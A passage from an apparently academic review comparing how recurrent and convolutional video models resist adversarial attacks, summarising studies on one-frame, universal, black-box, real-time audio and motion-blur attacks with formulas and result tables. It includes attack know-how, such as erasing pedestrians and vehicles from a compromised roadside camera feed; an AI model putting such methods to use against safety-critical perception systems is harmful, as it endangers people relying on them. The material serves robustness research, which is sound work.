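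The method is greedy, since it ignores what happens to a nudge later. This does no harm in the leaky memory of the 40-frame example, because a nudge in the right direction at any frame still points that way at the end, only weaker. In a gated network, a later gate may erase the nudge. Deka and colleagues compared the greedy attack with a perturbation optimised over the whole sequence, on a small GRU that classifies sine waves by period. On the signal they plotted, the two perturbations changed sign at about the same times, and both made the model misclassify it with more than 94% confidence. One signal and a network with a two-number state are weak evidence about video models.

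They also gave conditions under which an attack must exist. For this they used a variant that pushes the attacked state away from the state that the clean input would have produced. They proved that some perturbation makes the two states move steadily apart if the gap would keep growing even after the attacker stopped. For a vanilla RNN with tanh, they turned this into a condition on the recurrent weights $w_{ij}$:

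$$\cosh^2(z_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} |w_{ij}| < w_{ii}$$

Here $z_i$ is the total input to unit $i$, and $\cosh^2(z_i)$ is the reciprocal of the slope of tanh at $z_i$. Each unit must feed back into itself more strongly than all the other units together feed into it.

Deka and colleagues require this condition to hold at every possible state, which is impossible for a tanh network. As the states range from −1 to 1, $z_i$ reaches a size of at least $w_{ii}$, and $\cosh^2(w_{ii})$ is always larger than $w_{ii}$. The condition can hold only while the units stay near the steep middle of the curve, so in practice the proof covers only part of a sequence. It also guarantees only that the states separate, which could happen without changing the network's answer. For a faster version of the attack, the proof needs a further assumption that fails for some gaps whenever the state has more dimensions than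 the input, as it did in all four networks they tested. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on experiments.

One experiment used a vanilla RNN that reads images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% with perturbations of size 0.05 and to 29.76% with size 0.1. Another used a GRU that recognises activities from motion sensors worn on the body. The attack changed the model's prediction for all the sitting and standing signals, 85% to 89% of the signals for the three kinds of walking, and 21% of the lying-down signals. The model sometimes confused sitting and standing even without an attack. For film reviews, Deka and colleagues went through the text once, in reading order, and used the language model GPT-2 to suggest words that fit the context. They gave two successful examples, in which some sentences made little sense, but did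 not report a success rate.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has broken into a roadside camera's video link and wants to erase people and vehicles from the picture. The attack program finds each object with its own detector, searches backwards for the latest frame in which that part of the picture was empty, pastes the old background over the object, and blends the edges. It uses only the current frame and earlier ones. Against a YOLO-family detector, the attack succeeded on 94.48% of frames.

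The program took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, so it could handle roughly 6 to 13 frames a second, well short of 30. It also needs a nearly still camera, because the old background has to line up with the new frame. Since it replaces part of the picture, its success rate isn't comparable with those of attacks that limit the change to each pixel. YOLO detectors normally process each frame separately, so the test doesn't show whether a detector that kept information about a pedestrian from earlier frames would be harder to fool.

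### Acting before the input exists

Someone who plays a sound into a room or shines a light on a scene cannot hold an input back and alter it. By the time the attacker has observed a moment, the model has received it too. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a rule for the perturbation $r_t$:

$$r_t = g(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-d-1})$$

The function $g$ is the attacker's program and $d$ is the delay before it can act. The attacker can influence the whole input at the start of the sequence, before observing any of it, but can no longer change anything by the time it has observed all of it.

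Gong and colleagues tested their method on one-second recordings of ten spoken commands. The attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise and had to choose when to play them. They first ran an offline attack that searched the complete recording for the five best moments by trial and error, calling the target model about 750 times per recording. They then trained an LSTM to predict those moments from the part of the recording already played. It updated its prediction every 0.01 seconds and played a burst as soon as a predicted moment arrived.

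At the loudest setting, the live attack changed the answer on up to 43.5% of recordings, while the best offline attack reached 90.5%. Judging by timing, the live attack's lack of access to future audio explains little of this gap. Its predictions differed from the offline attack's timing by 0.1135 seconds on average, and still by 0.1091 seconds when it had the whole recording. Most of the timing error came from imperfect imitation of the offline attack, which was hard to copy partly because its search gave different results from run to run.

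The target in this experiment was a convolutional model, and only the attacker used a recurrent one. The result shows that an attacker can plan a perturbation after observing only part of the input, but it gives no evidence on whether a recurrent target is easier to attack this way. Speech may also be more predictable over a tenth of a second than a scene with fast-moving objects.

Perturbing early frames helps an attack only if the effect lasts into later ones. *Immune2V* (2026), which adds perturbations to photographs to stop AI systems from animating them, describes a case where the effect faded. The target system encodes video with 3D convolutions that cover only current and past frames. Perturbing the first frame distorted the first time slice of the encoding, but later slices quickly returned to normal. The frames after the first were blank, so nothing renewed the perturbation. In the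 CNN+RNN classifier that Wei and colleagues attacked, by contrast, altering early frames usually caused the later, clean frames to be mislabelled.

### Perturbations that work wherever the clip begins

An attacker using a universal perturbation doesn't need to observe anything first, but against a 3D CNN the pattern has to line up with the model's clips. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) tested C3D, which uses a 16-frame window. They computed ordinary perturbations for overlapping clips and compared the patterns that the same frame received in each. When a frame's position in the clip moved by one place, the correlation between its two patterns averaged between 0.32 and 0.47, where 1 would mean identical patterns. A perturbation designed for one starting point is therefore largely wrong for the next.

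Their solution was a circular perturbation. The attacker repeats a pattern of 16 frames, $p_1$ to $p_{16}$, without a break. If the model's clip starts at the fifth frame, it contains $p_5$ to $p_{16}$ followed by $p_1$ to $p_4$. Every clip contains the same 16 frames in the same circular order, so the attacker needs a pattern that works for all 16 rotations.

Li and colleagues also wanted the attack to go unnoticed, so it had to hide one action and leave the classification of others intact. They trained a network to generate the pattern $p$ by minimising

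$$\sum_{o=0}^{15}\left[\lambda \sum_{x \in A} -\log\big(1 - Q(x + p^{(o)})\big) + \sum_{x \in B} -\log Q(x + p^{(o)})\right]$$

where $p^{(o)}$ is the pattern rotated by $o$ frames and $Q$ is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label. $A$ contains the clips of the action to be hidden, $B$ contains all other clips, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term is small when the model misses the hidden action, and the second when it gets everything else right. Without the second term, a universal perturbation hid the action on 84.01% of clips, but C3D then classified only 45.2% of the other clips correctly.

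With the clips perfectly aligned, a pattern trained for one starting point did slightly better than the circular one. Averaged over all starting points, it did much worse:

| Hidden action | Pattern | Hidden action missed | Other actions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | One starting point | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| | Circular | 84% | 87.52% |
| | Same on every frame | 87.58% | 83.37% |
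| Sliding hand right (Jester) | One starting point | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| | Circular | 85.14% | 81.03% |
| | Same on every frame | 84.64% | 80.04% |

Jester is a set of short videos of hand gestures. Li and colleagues report the two UCF101 figures for the circular pattern in an inconsistent order, so the gap of about four points between the circular and constant patterns means little. The circular pattern's advantage over the pattern for one starting point is much larger and appears on both datasets.

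A constant pattern has no alignment problem, and its success suggests that C3D recognises many UCF101 actions largely by appearance. The constant pattern did less well on shaking a hand, which has no similar gesture in the dataset. It hid the gesture on 70.92% of clips, against 79.03% for the circular pattern, and C3D classified only 54.83% of the other gestures correctly.

Li and colleagues attacked only C3D, with full access to its weights. With a continuously running recurrent model, the attacker has no clip boundary to guess, but the model's state depends on all its earlier input, so a universal pattern would have to work from many different states. Training the pattern over 16 rotations doesn't ensure that it will. A constant pattern may be the simplest candidate, since the leaky memory in the 40-frame example let a steady change through at almost full strength.

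### Using a video's movement to save queries

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries, usually by adding random noise to the video, observing how the model's scores change, and keeping the directions that help the attack. This is slow because a clip has hundreds of thousands of pixel values and random noise changes each one independently. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of queries by giving the noise the same structure as the movement in the video.

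They first build a motion map, which records how far each point has moved horizontally and vertically over a short interval. They take it either from the motion vectors that video compression produces or from optical flow. The map then rearranges the random noise $r$:

$$r_s[x, y] = r[u, v], \qquad (u, v) = m[x, y]$$

The attacker gives the pixel at $(x, y)$ the noise value stored at position $(u, v)$, where $(u, v)$ is the pixel's movement in the map $m$. If a ball moves by (4, 5), every pixel of the ball gets the noise value at (4, 5). Pixels that don't move all share the value at (0, 0). The attacker then queries the model twice, once with a small amount of this noise added to the current gradient estimate and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the model's scores shows which way to correct the estimate. The attacker then takes a gradient-sign step and repeats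 the process.

Zhang and colleagues limited the change to 3% of the pixel range and allowed 60,000 queries per video. They attacked I3D and TSN2D, which applies an image CNN to individual frames and combines the results. On UCF101, the average numbers of queries and the success rates were:

| Attack | I3D | TSN2D |
|---|---|---|
| E-Bandits, an image attack extended to video | 10,590 (89.1%) | 24,890 (66.3%) |
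| V-BAD, an earlier black-box video attack | 8,819 (97.0%) | 17,638 (91.1%) |
| Motion-Excited Sampler with motion vectors | 4,748 (98.0%) | 5,353 (99.0%) |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the movement itself mattered by replacing the values in the motion map while leaving the moving regions in place. The attack needed more queries when it kept only the locations of movement. On a subset of Kinetics-400, attacking I3D took 3,089 queries with the true map, 10,250 with random values and 8,610 with values that increased across the picture.

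Both substitute maps, however, also broke up the groups of pixels that share a noise value. Coarser noise might therefore explain part of the reduction in queries, regardless of movement. Consistent with this, motion vectors, which are constant over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, needed fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel optical flow in seven of eight comparisons. A map with randomly placed blocks of the same size would have separated the effect of coarser noise from that of movement.

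The attack is "motion-aware" only in how it chooses its noise. Objects in the altered video move exactly as they did before, so it is not a motion attack in the sense used here, and its results don't show how a model performs when the camera shakes or a ball moves fast. The attack also can't run live, because it computes the motion map from a finished video and submits that video to the model thousands of times. At 30 queries a second, the 4,748 queries for I3D would take more than two and a half minutes.

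Later black-box attacks mostly use fewer queries by choosing which parts of a video to change. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes one that learns to pick key frames and another, AstFocus, that picks key frames and regions together. *TenAd* (2025), which presents a black-box attack on video classifiers, calls the area relatively unexplored.

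Zhang and colleagues concluded from their query counts that models with higher accuracy on clean video are probably more robust. I3D was more accurate than TSN2D on all four datasets they used, and it took more queries to fool on three of them. On UCF101, TSN2D took more queries, even though I3D was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. Neither model is recurrent, so the results compare convolution across frames with convolution within them.

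## Direct comparisons on video classification

Several studies have run the same attack on recurrent and convolutional video classifiers. Their robustness rankings conflict, often because the models or the attacks differed in ways unrelated to recurrent memory.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison would isolate the effect of memory if it met five conditions:

- Both models use the same frame encoder. Otherwise a weak encoder can make a recurrent model look fragile, whatever its memory does.
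- Both models are about equally accurate on clean video. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 52% and a rival label 48%, a tiny perturbation is enough to change the answer. A lead of 95% to 5% usually takes a larger one.
- The attacker has the same perturbation budget against each model, measured in the same way.
- The attack suits each model and runs until further steps stop helping. An attack that always alters the first frame favours a model that depends little on that frame.
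- The researchers check for gradient masking.

None of the studies below meets all five.

### One altered frame

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, built DeepSAVA, an attack that can fool a model by altering a single frame of a 40-frame video. It adds noise to the frame and also moves its pixels slightly:

$$\hat{X} = N \cdot M + S(U, X, M)$$

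Here $M$ is the mask that picks the frame, $N$ is the noise, $U$ says how far each pixel moves, and $S$ carries out the movement. The attack then searches for the noise and movement that minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{X}, X)\big) - \ell(\hat{X})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on the correct label and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on visible change. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and equals 1 when two images are identical. Mu and colleagues preferred it to the usual norms because a slight rotation changes many pixel values a lot but looks almost the same to a person.

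The mask is either on or off for each frame, so the attacker can't use a gradient to choose the frame. DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation instead. It picks a frame, optimises a perturbation for it, records how well that worked, and uses all the results so far to decide which frame to try next. On 100 UCF101 videos, this search reached the same fooling rates as trying every frame, in about 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

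Mu and colleagues attacked a CNN+LSTM, the 3D CNN I3D, and the image CNN Inception-v3. They used 200 test videos from UCF101, as well as HMDB51, a dataset covering 51 human actions. For comparison, they applied Wei and colleagues' older sparse attack, which only adds noise, to the first frame.

| Dataset | Attack on one frame | CNN+LSTM | Inception-v3 | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | Older sparse attack, first frame | 52.8% | 42.3% | 10.1% |
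| | DeepSAVA, first frame | 56.2% | 68.9% | 47.6% |
| | DeepSAVA, searched frame | 57.2% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| HMDB51 | Older sparse attack, first frame | 95.2% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| | DeepSAVA, first frame | 99.3% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| | DeepSAVA, searched frame | 100% | 74.7% | 99.9% |

On UCF101, I3D looks by far the most robust under the older attack, and the CNN+LSTM looks the least robust. Under DeepSAVA with the frame search, the CNN+LSTM looks the most robust and I3D the least. Mu and colleagues concluded that the CNN+LSTM is the most robust of the three models, but their HMDB51 results contradict this. On that dataset, DeepSAVA fooled the CNN+LSTM on every video, and Inception-v3 was the most robust.

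### Why the ranking reversed

Most of the reversal comes from the choice of frame. On UCF101, adding noise to the first frame fooled I3D on 10.1% of videos, moving that frame's pixels fooled it on 30.0%, and doing both fooled it on 47.6%. Searching for the best frame to attack then more than doubled that last rate. The same four attacks fooled the CNN+LSTM on 52.8%, 55.3%, 56.2% and 57.2% of videos.

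The search tended to choose early frames against the CNN+LSTM, so the older attack, which was fixed on the first frame, was close to the best one. Against I3D, the chosen position varied, and the first frame isn't among the weak ones that Hwang and colleagues found. The older attack therefore hit a weak point in the CNN+LSTM but not in I3D.

The search barely helped against Inception-v3, as expected of a model that treats all frames alike. Even so, a fooling rate of 70% is surprisingly high, because changing one frame in 40 can only slightly move an average of probabilities. Either the top class's lead was very narrow in most videos, or the model combined its frames in another way, such as averaging raw scores, which have no upper limit.

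The older attack's 10.1% on I3D also partly reflects the main test's limit of 100 steps per attack. Mu and colleagues also ran tests with a fixed budget and up to 500 steps. With an $l_{2,1}$ budget of 0.1, the older attack fooled I3D on 60% of videos and the CNN+LSTM on 58.6%, so the large gap between them disappeared. All the published percentages for the CNN+LSTM in these tests are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the tests used about 70 videos and that the 1.4-point difference is a single video.

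The frame search still made a difference at the same budget. DeepSAVA fooled I3D on 91.3% of videos and the CNN+LSTM on 57.1%, a gap too large to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence that a CNN+LSTM can resist a one-frame attack better than a 3D CNN, but it covers only one dataset and one model of each kind.

Mu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for the CNN+LSTM and 1.0 for the other two models, which penalised visible changes more heavily in attacks on the CNN+LSTM. The heavier penalty made no difference to DeepSAVA on the first frame, which fooled the CNN+LSTM on 56.94% of videos whether $\lambda$ was 0.8, 1.0 or 1.5. The models also differed in accuracy, but Mu and colleagues describe I3D as the most accurate of the three, so low accuracy can't explain why I3D was so easy to fool. The encoders and their training also differed. The CNN+LSTM's encoder had learned from ImageNet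 photos, while I3D had learned from Kinetics videos.

The success rate of one-frame attacks on the CNN+LSTM on UCF101 stayed between 47% and 59% across all the budgets, values of $\lambda$ and choices of frame. Even a one-frame version of Pony and colleagues' colour flicker reached 48.5%. The successful DeepSAVA attacks took about nine steps on average, out of the 100 allowed. The videos therefore seem to fall into two groups, those the model misclassifies after a small change found within a few steps and those it still classifies correctly after all 100.

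A single frame may have too little influence in the second group. This fits the result for four altered frames, where DeepSAVA fooled the CNN+LSTM on 93.5% of videos, close to the 91.8% that Wei and colleagues reported for their attack. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern. All the attacks in this comparison used gradients, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Perturbations carried over to other models

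Mu and colleagues also computed perturbations on one model and tried them on others, this time altering seven frames. They added a GRU and a vanilla RNN to the three earlier models, and all the recurrent models used Inception-v3 features.

The paper's description of its results table conflicts with its discussion of the results over which models were used to compute the perturbations and which were attacked with them. If the discussion is right, perturbations computed on I3D fooled the LSTM on 54.6% of videos, while those computed on the LSTM fooled I3D on only 10.1%. The corresponding rates for Inception-v3 and the LSTM were 52.2% and 24.4%. If the table description is right, each pair of numbers swaps, and the recurrent models resist better.

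The first reading agrees with Wei and colleagues' transfer tests, in which perturbations from a pooling model worked well on LSTMs and GRUs, but perturbations from those models worked less well on the pooling model. The encoder could also explain this without involving memory, since a perturbation computed on Inception-v3 may already disturb the features the recurrent models depend on. But that can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations from I3D, which has a different encoder, transferred to the LSTM about as well.

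Transfer between the LSTM and the GRU was strong under either interpretation, at about 85% in both directions. An attacker who knows only that the target is a gated recurrent model could therefore train a substitute and expect most perturbations made on it to work against the target, at least if both use the same encoder.

### Black-box attacks on CNN+LSTM and I3D

Black-box attacks can help check for gradient masking. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, introduced V-BAD and tested it on a CNN+LSTM and I3D. The attack repeats these steps:

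1. Compute a rough perturbation for each frame on three public image classifiers.
2. Divide each frame's perturbation into a grid of 8 by 8 patches.
3. Query the target model 48 times to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, to apply each patch.
4. Change the video by a small step and start again.

For a 32-frame clip, the attacker has to estimate 2,048 patch weights rather than a value for every pixel. Jiang and colleagues limited the change to 5% of the pixel range and the attack to 300,000 queries. They attacked one correctly classified video from each class and tried two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer that the attacker has chosen in advance. The average numbers of queries for successful attacks were:

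| Goal | Model | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | I3D | 3,642 | 1,152 | 1,012 |
| | CNN+LSTM | 784 | 197 | 293 |
| A chosen wrong answer | I3D | 60,687 | 34,260 | 54,528 |
| | CNN+LSTM | 84,294 | 44,944 | 70,897 |

The untargeted attack succeeded on every video, and the targeted attack on 93% to 100%. It was thus much easier to make the CNN+LSTM misclassify a video, but harder to make it predict a particular wrong class. On HMDB51, 197 queries allow only about four steps of the attack.

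Jiang and colleagues attributed the targeted result to the CNN+LSTM's lower accuracy. It scored 76.3% on UCF101, compared with 91.3% for I3D, and trailed I3D by 19 points on HMDB51 and 12 on Kinetics-400. On their account, a less accurate model resists targeted attacks somewhat better, but not untargeted ones. If so, neither the targeted nor the untargeted result is strong evidence about how memory affects robustness.

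They also suggested that perturbations from image classifiers transfer well to the CNN+LSTM because it encodes frames with an image CNN. Its encoder was a ResNet-101, and one of the three public classifiers was the closely related ResNet-50. Results on UCF101 from two simpler versions of the attack, which start from a constant pattern instead, support this explanation. In untargeted attacks, one version needed 8,674 queries to fool the CNN+LSTM and 5,143 to fool I3D, while the other needed 12,628 and 11,571. The CNN+LSTM was therefore slightly harder to fool on that dataset when the attack didn't use image classifiers. On HMDB51 and Kinetics-400, it was easier to fool than I3D with all three versions. The two models also received different input, since the CNN+LSTM processed only every fifth frame.

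Query counts can vary a great deal between research groups, even for the same attack and architecture. In *StyleFool*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked no recurrent models in their main experiments, only C3D and I3D, but they also reran V-BAD with the same limits on pixel changes and queries. Their untargeted V-BAD attacks on I3D took 10,437 queries on UCF101 and 3,447 on HMDB51, about three times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed. The gap Jiang and colleagues found between I3D and the CNN+LSTM was not much larger, at a factor of 3.5 to 5.8, so a single run of each model is weak evidence for a difference between architectures.

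### Perturbed frames at the end of a video

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, attacked the end of the video instead of the early frames. They appended closing frames with text such as "thanks for watching" and perturbed only those frames. They tested a CNN+LSTM and five 3D CNNs on videos that the models had classified correctly. They computed a separate perturbation for each video, then a universal one for all videos. The table gives the fooling rates on UCF101, with the mean change per pixel in brackets, on the paper's own scale.

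| Model | Separate perturbation | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 100% (0.02) | 47.1% (0.16) |
| P3D | 100% (0.02) | 98.4% (0.25) |
| I3D-ResNet | 100% (0.05) | 98.1% (0.52) |
| I3D-Inception | 99.5% (0.08) | 69.3% (1.25) |
| ResNet3D | 95.1% (0.09) | 96.6% (1.21) |
| C3D | 97.3% (0.14) | 98.1% (1.21) |

With separate perturbations, the attack needed the smallest changes against the CNN+LSTM and P3D, a network that approximates each 3D filter with a spatial filter and a temporal filter. An LSTM can therefore be very sensitive to the last frames as well as the first, as we would expect from the 40-frame example when the output is read from the last state. But P3D has no state and was just as sensitive, so the result doesn't show that memory is the cause.

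The CNN+LSTM and P3D were also similarly vulnerable in another test, where Chen and colleagues perturbed only the letters of the closing text, which covered 11% to 16% of each frame. Across three designs of the closing frame, the attack fooled the CNN+LSTM on 84.8% to 88.6% of videos and P3D on 86.2% to 91.4%. It fooled C3D on at most 28.8% and I3D-Inception on at most 4.0%.

The universal attack, by contrast, fooled the CNN+LSTM least often, but its perturbations were much larger for most of the 3D CNNs. P3D's perturbation was the closest in size to the CNN+LSTM's. On HMDB51, it was smaller than the CNN+LSTM's (0.15 against 0.21), yet the attack fooled P3D on 97.4% of videos and the CNN+LSTM on 45.7%.

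Memory could explain this difference. By the time the closing frames arrive, the LSTM's state depends on the whole video, so frames that push one video's state towards a wrong answer may not do the same for another's. But a model can resist a universal perturbation without memory. On HMDB51, the attack fooled I3D-Inception, which has no recurrent memory, on only 2.3% of videos.

The CNN+LSTM and I3D-ResNet come closest to sharing an encoder, because Chen and colleagues started both from the same kind of ResNet, trained on ImageNet. Which of the two resisted better depended on the attack. When each video had its own perturbation, fooling the CNN+LSTM took less than half as much change as fooling the I3D-ResNet. The universal perturbation fooled the CNN+LSTM half as often as the I3D-ResNet, but with only about a third of the change.

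Targeted attacks again succeeded less often against the recurrent model. When Chen and colleagues perturbed the original frames, they forced a chosen label on the CNN+LSTM in 61.6% of UCF101 attempts and 55.8% of HMDB51 attempts. With perturbations of similar size, the rates for the five 3D CNNs were at least 84.6% on UCF101 and 96.8% on HMDB51. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' result and adds white-box evidence. The CNN+LSTM's lower rates could still reflect attacks that stopped too early, since each attack had at most 40 steps.

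Chen and colleagues also computed perturbations on five of the six models together and used them to attack the sixth. On UCF101, this fooled the unseen CNN+LSTM on 77.6% of videos, a higher rate than for any other unseen model. When the five models included the CNN+LSTM, the rate ranged from 50.0% to 83.7%, so including it didn't reliably help. The perturbation was therefore not closely fitted to the CNN+LSTM, and the unfamiliar ending may have caused some of the errors by itself. Chen and colleagues show a video on which the plain ending left the label unchanged, but one video doesn't show how often that happens.

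Frames that contain no action can make convolutional models vulnerable in radar recordings as well as in ordinary video. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that recognise hand gestures from radar. They padded recordings shorter than 50 frames with a typical background frame, and found that an attacker could change a CNN's prediction by perturbing only this padding.

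### Newer models and the role of averaging

The models in these comparisons date from the 2010s. VCR-Bench covers many newer ones, though none is recurrent. Plinskiy and colleagues concluded from their results that robustness depends less on whether a model is a CNN or a transformer than on how it combines evidence across frames, which makes the benchmark relevant to the question of memory.

They attacked the models on a fixed set of 100 videos from Kinetics-400, with up to 20 steps for white-box attacks and 200 for black-box attacks, and averaged the success rates over all attacks. Their published table contains 19 of the 30 models. Eight of them show the range:

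| Model | How it combines frames | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | Adapts its weights to each frame | 80.0% | 49.5% |
| TSM | Shifts some features to neighbouring frames | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| TSN | Averages the scores of single frames | 67.8% | 58.4% |
| TSM with a non-local block | Also compares distant positions and frames | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| TimeSformer | Uses attention within and across frames | 75.2% | 66.1% |
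| TANet | Adapts its temporal filters to each video | 60.6% | 67.0% |
| C2D | Pools the features of single frames | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| R(2+1)D | Uses separate spatial and temporal filters | 47.0% | 76.9% |

The results support the first half of the claim. Attacks succeeded 64.3% of the time on average against the seven convolutional models and 65.8% against the twelve transformer-based models, while success rates among the convolutional models ranged from 54.9% to 76.9%. Clean accuracy also explains little, since its correlation with attack success across the 19 models was only about −0.15.

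The second half is harder to defend. TSN has no temporal filters and averages the scores of individual frames, yet only two of the other 18 models were more robust. C2D also applies an image CNN to each frame and combines the results by pooling, but attacks succeeded against it 10.8 percentage points more often than against TSN. Adding a non-local block to TSM, which gave it a more elaborate way to combine frames, made it easier to attack. Plinskiy and colleagues point to temporal adaptivity as a likely source of TAdaFormer's robustness, but TANet also adapts to the video and was much less robust.

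Many of these gaps are also too small to be reliable. A model with 65% accuracy classifies about 65 of the 100 videos correctly, and a success rate near 60% on 65 videos has a standard error of about six points. The 3.5-point gap between TSM and TSN could easily be due to chance, but the 27-point gap between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D is much harder to explain by chance.

Averaging over attacks can also distort the comparison between models. Plinskiy and colleagues give separate results for seven attacks. Without a defence, five of them succeeded on 87.5% to 93.0% of correctly classified videos, while the other two succeeded on 9.6% and 12.6%. If one of the five strong attacks failed completely on one model for technical reasons, the average success rate against that model, with all seven attacks weighted equally, would fall by about 13 points, which is more than the gap between TSN and C2D.

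TAdaFormer's result may partly reflect attacks that stopped too soon. The attacks on it took an average of 18.9 steps, close to the white-box limit of 20, compared with 16.2 for TSN and 14.7 for TSM. They also changed the video more than the attacks on any other model. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that weak optimisation can look like robustness, and that longer attacks or larger budgets may change the rankings.

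TSN is nevertheless a useful baseline for recurrent models. If memory protects against attack, a recurrent model should be more robust than plain averaging with the same encoder. Wei and colleagues made a comparison close to this test, and the pooling model without memory resisted attack better than the recurrent ones.

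## Motion itself as the attack: blur, shake and large displacement

Motion attacks use real or simulated movement, whereas the attacks described so far alter pixel values and leave the movement in the video unchanged. Fast movement blurs each frame and increases how far objects move between frames.

### Blur within a frame, displacement between frames

A camera collects light for a short exposure time $\tau$. If an object moves during that time, the frame records an average of all the positions it passed through:

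$$B(p) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} I(p,t)\,dt \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i(p)$$

Here $I(p,t)$ is the light that reaches pixel $p$ at moment $t$. The sum on the right replaces the continuous exposure with $N$ sharp pictures in quick succession, which is how programs usually compute artificial motion blur.

Suppose an object crosses the picture at 1,000 pixels a second. An exposure of 10 milliseconds smears it over 10 pixels. At 30 frames a second, the object also jumps 33 pixels between frames. Cutting the exposure to 2 milliseconds would reduce the smear to 2 pixels, but the jump would still be 33.

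The jump matters to trackers that link detections by how much they overlap. The usual measure is the intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For two boxes of equal height and width $w$, shifted sideways by $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

Two 40-pixel-wide boxes offset by 33 pixels share 7 pixels of a combined width of 73, so their intersection over union is about 0.10, which is too low for many tracking rules to match them. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames a second halves the offset and raises the intersection over union to about 0.41.

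Many trackers predict where an object will be in the next frame and compare the new detection with the predicted box. An object moving at a steady 1,000 pixels a second is easy to match, because the predicted box moves too. The match fails when the tracker didn't predict the displacement, for example because the camera turned suddenly.

### Adversarial blur on image classifiers

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, turned the averaging formula into an attack on single photographs. Their program first finds the most prominent object in the photograph. It shifts the object and the background along straight lines in $N$ small steps and averages the resulting pictures:

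$$x^*_p = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_{p,i}\,x^{(i)}_p, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_{p,i} = 1$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the photograph after step $i$, and $k_{p,i}$ is the weight of that step at pixel $p$. The attack uses gradients to adjust the weights, and the direction and distance of each of the two movements, until the classifier makes a mistake.

The attack constrains the blur to keep it plausible. All object pixels share one set of weights and all background pixels share another, because parts of a rigid object normally move together. The unshifted picture must keep the largest weight. The attack also limits how far the movement goes and how many pictures contribute.

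Guo and colleagues computed the blur using Inception-v3 and also tested it on three other CNNs. The table gives the share of images that fooled each network. The last row gives results for a standard noise attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps.

| Change to the image | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
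| Adversarial motion blur | 65.6% | 31.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial blur with separate weights for every pixel | 89.2% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Noise attack (MI-FGSM) | 97.8% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 47.7% |

Giving every pixel its own weights made the attack much stronger, but the result looked like noise instead of blur. Requiring the blur to look like movement lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 by about 24 percentage points. The motion blur fooled four defended models on 31.0% to 48.7% of images, compared with 6.9% to 20.5% for the noise attack in the table. The strongest noise attack in the study did about as well as the blur on those models, at 37.4% to 47.1%.

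A real exposure weights every moment equally, so an attacker who moves a camera can choose only its path. To test an attack under this limit, Guo and colleagues fixed these weights, made the object and background move together, and flew a simulated camera past parked cars along the computed path. The filmed blur fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of attempts, and the computed blur in 97.6%. On the other three networks, the computed blur succeeded 82.9% to 90.2% of the time, while the filmed blur succeeded only 9.7% to 14.6% of the time.

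The loss may occur because the computed blur shifts a flat picture, whereas a moving camera shifts nearby objects further than distant ones, though Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. Because of the loss, an attacker moving a camera to fool an unknown network would have much less success than the computed images suggest. In a small test outside the simulator, with a phone and a cup, both the computed and the photographed blur fooled Inception-v3.

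Guo and colleagues also applied two deblurring networks to the images before classification. The better one usually removed more than half of the errors that ordinary motion blur caused, but it was less effective against the adversarial blur. All the networks in their main tests are CNNs that process one image at a time, so the results provide no evidence on whether memory affects robustness.

### Adversarial blur on trackers

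A tracker receives a box around an object in the first frame and has to find the object in every later one. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) extended the blur attack to this task and took the movement from the video itself. The attack computes the optical flow $U_t$ between the previous frame and the current one, divides it into small steps, and uses it to create 17 pictures between the two. It then adds these up:

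$$U_t^i = W_t^i \odot U_t, \qquad \hat{I}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_t^i \odot I_t^i$$

$W_t^i$ sets the pace, which is how much of the movement happens in step $i$. $A_t^i$ sets how much light the frame collects from picture $i$. At every pixel, the pace values must add up to 1, and so must the light values. For ordinary blur, the values within each set are equal. The movement comes from the optical flow, so the blur follows the directions in which things moved.

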